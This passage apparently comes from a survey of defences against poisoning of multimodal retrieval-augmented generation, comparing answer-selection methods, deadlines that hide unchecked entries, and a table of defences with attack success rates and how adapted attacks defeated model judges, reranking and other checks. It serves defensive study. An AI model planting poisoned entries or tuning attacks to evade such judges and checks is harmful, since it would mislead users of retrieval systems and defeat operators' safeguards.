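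Source-aware trust resolution generates three answers: one from memory, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and image together. A language model then rates how reliable the evidence looks and proposes which answer to use. The Field-Selector version uses the answer from memory whenever the text looks weak, suspicious or contradictory. TextTrust, a simpler method, checks only the retrieved text and chooses between the text answer and the answer from memory.

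The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well trusted evidence supports the answers. They are averages over accurate and falsified images, and every step used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Accurate text | Falsified text |
|---|---|---|
| Always use text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 |
| Always answer from memory | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 |

Field-Selector loses 0.027 when the text is accurate and gains 0.261 when it is false, and it needs three extra model calls. TextTrust needs only one extra call and averaged 0.800 over the two conditions, compared with 0.816 for Field-Selector, a difference that could be due to chance.

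Field-Selector's gain comes almost entirely from ignoring the store: it chose the answer from memory in 98.9% of cases with falsified text. This works for well-known subjects, where memory alone scored 0.765, but not for questions like the one about the railway bridge. The result also depended on the model. With Llama 3.2, Field-Selector lowered the score on falsified text from 0.376 to 0.255.

Eletter and colleagues found that when the text was accurate, falsified images had little effect, changing the average score by at most 0.026. Most of the questions could be answered from text, so this result doesn't show that altered images are harmless in systems that depend on pictures. The model that chose between the answers received only the captions and other text stored with each image, not the pixels. In an attack that alters only the image, that text is still accurate, so this kind of check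 would not detect the change.

### Holding back new entries

All the checks on stored images take time, and a poisoned entry can do damage before they finish. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, studied how long an unchecked entry should remain searchable. Their system makes each new entry visible at once but hides it again if the check hasn't finished by a deadline. The time for which anyone can retrieve an unchecked entry is then at most

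$$E_u\le T_p+\delta_{\text{hide}}$$

where $T_p$ is the time allowed and $\delta_{\text{hide}}$ is the delay before the search actually stops returning the entry. A separate timer enforces the deadline, so the limit holds even when the checks have fallen behind.

The experiment compared four policies on a store of 600 newsgroup posts, with a backlog of checks, a one-second deadline and a checker that made no mistakes. The counts are medians from five runs.

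| Policy | Poisoned results returned | When honest entries become searchable |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | At once |
| Check before showing | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Show during the check, no deadline | 34 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Show during the check, with a deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds, but later hidden for about 5 seconds |

The deadline is useful for a service that can't wait six seconds for new content. A shop catalogue or photo archive can wait, so checking first is better for them. The wait would also leave time for purification, which needs about a second of GPU work, or for comparing two encoders. With QB-Norm, an operator could keep new images hidden until the next scheduled update, which would stop new hubs from getting through between updates.

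These defences don't help if the check is poor. When Xu and colleagues replaced the perfect checker with a real detector, it caught 125 of 128 poisoned texts made by the method it was tuned on, but only 4 of 64 made another way. It also rejected 65 of 320 unpoisoned texts. Poisoned texts that passed the check stayed searchable until the end of the test.

Once someone identifies a poisoned entry, the operator has to decide how much else to remove. In one test by Xu and colleagues, removing everything from the same source caught all the poisoned entries, but about 83% of the entries removed were legitimate. Removing only the same upload batch lowered that share to about 43%, and removing only the entries traced to the poisoned item lowered it to zero. This last option requires reliable records of where each entry came from.

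### The defences compared

Researchers have tested only some of these defences on images altered within a pixel budget. The table marks the others, which were tested on text or visible fakes.

| Defence | Tested on | Effect | Cost | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification | Altered images, clean-label pairs | Attacker's answer fell from 88% to about 22% | Normal accuracy fell from 82% to 70%; about one GPU-second per image | No |
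| JPEG, blurring and similar changes | Altered images, general hubs | An adapted hub still came first for 24.6% of captions | Right photo first 14.1% less often | Yes |
| DSPrompt | Altered images with malicious text | Attacker's answer fell from 60% to 12% for clean-label pairs | Embedding the store again; some changes to normal results | During training |
| QB-Norm | Altered images, hubs | General hub first fell from 85.1% to 0%; cluster hub only from 100% to 95.3% | A large query bank and frequent updates | No |
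| Rewording the question | Altered images, clean-label pairs | Attacker's answer fell from 94% to 74% on InfoSeek, and from 88% to 87% on OVEN | One model call per question | No |
| Searching with the visitor's photo only | Altered images, clean-label pairs | Attacker's answer fell from 95% to 60% | Normal accuracy fell from 95% to 35% | No |
| Retrieving five pages | Altered page images | Stopped the attack on CLIP until the attacker adapted; still worked with GME | Longer input for the generator | Yes |
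| Model judge | Altered page images | Two of three judges gave the attack ratings near zero; adapted attacks defeated the judge they targeted | Extra model calls; some honest answers blocked | Yes |
| Chunking and reranking | Text only | Best chunk kept 32% of the poison's similarity, or 81% after adaptation | An extra scoring step | Yes |
| Separate answers and a vote | Text only | One attack still succeeded on 20–43% of questions | One model call per entry | No |
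| Field-Selector | False text and visible fakes | Score on false text rose from 0.490 to 0.751 | Score on accurate text fell from 0.908 to 0.881; three extra model calls | No |
| Time limit on unchecked entries | Text only | Poisoned results fell from 49 to 7 | Honest entries disappeared for about 5 seconds during a backlog | No |
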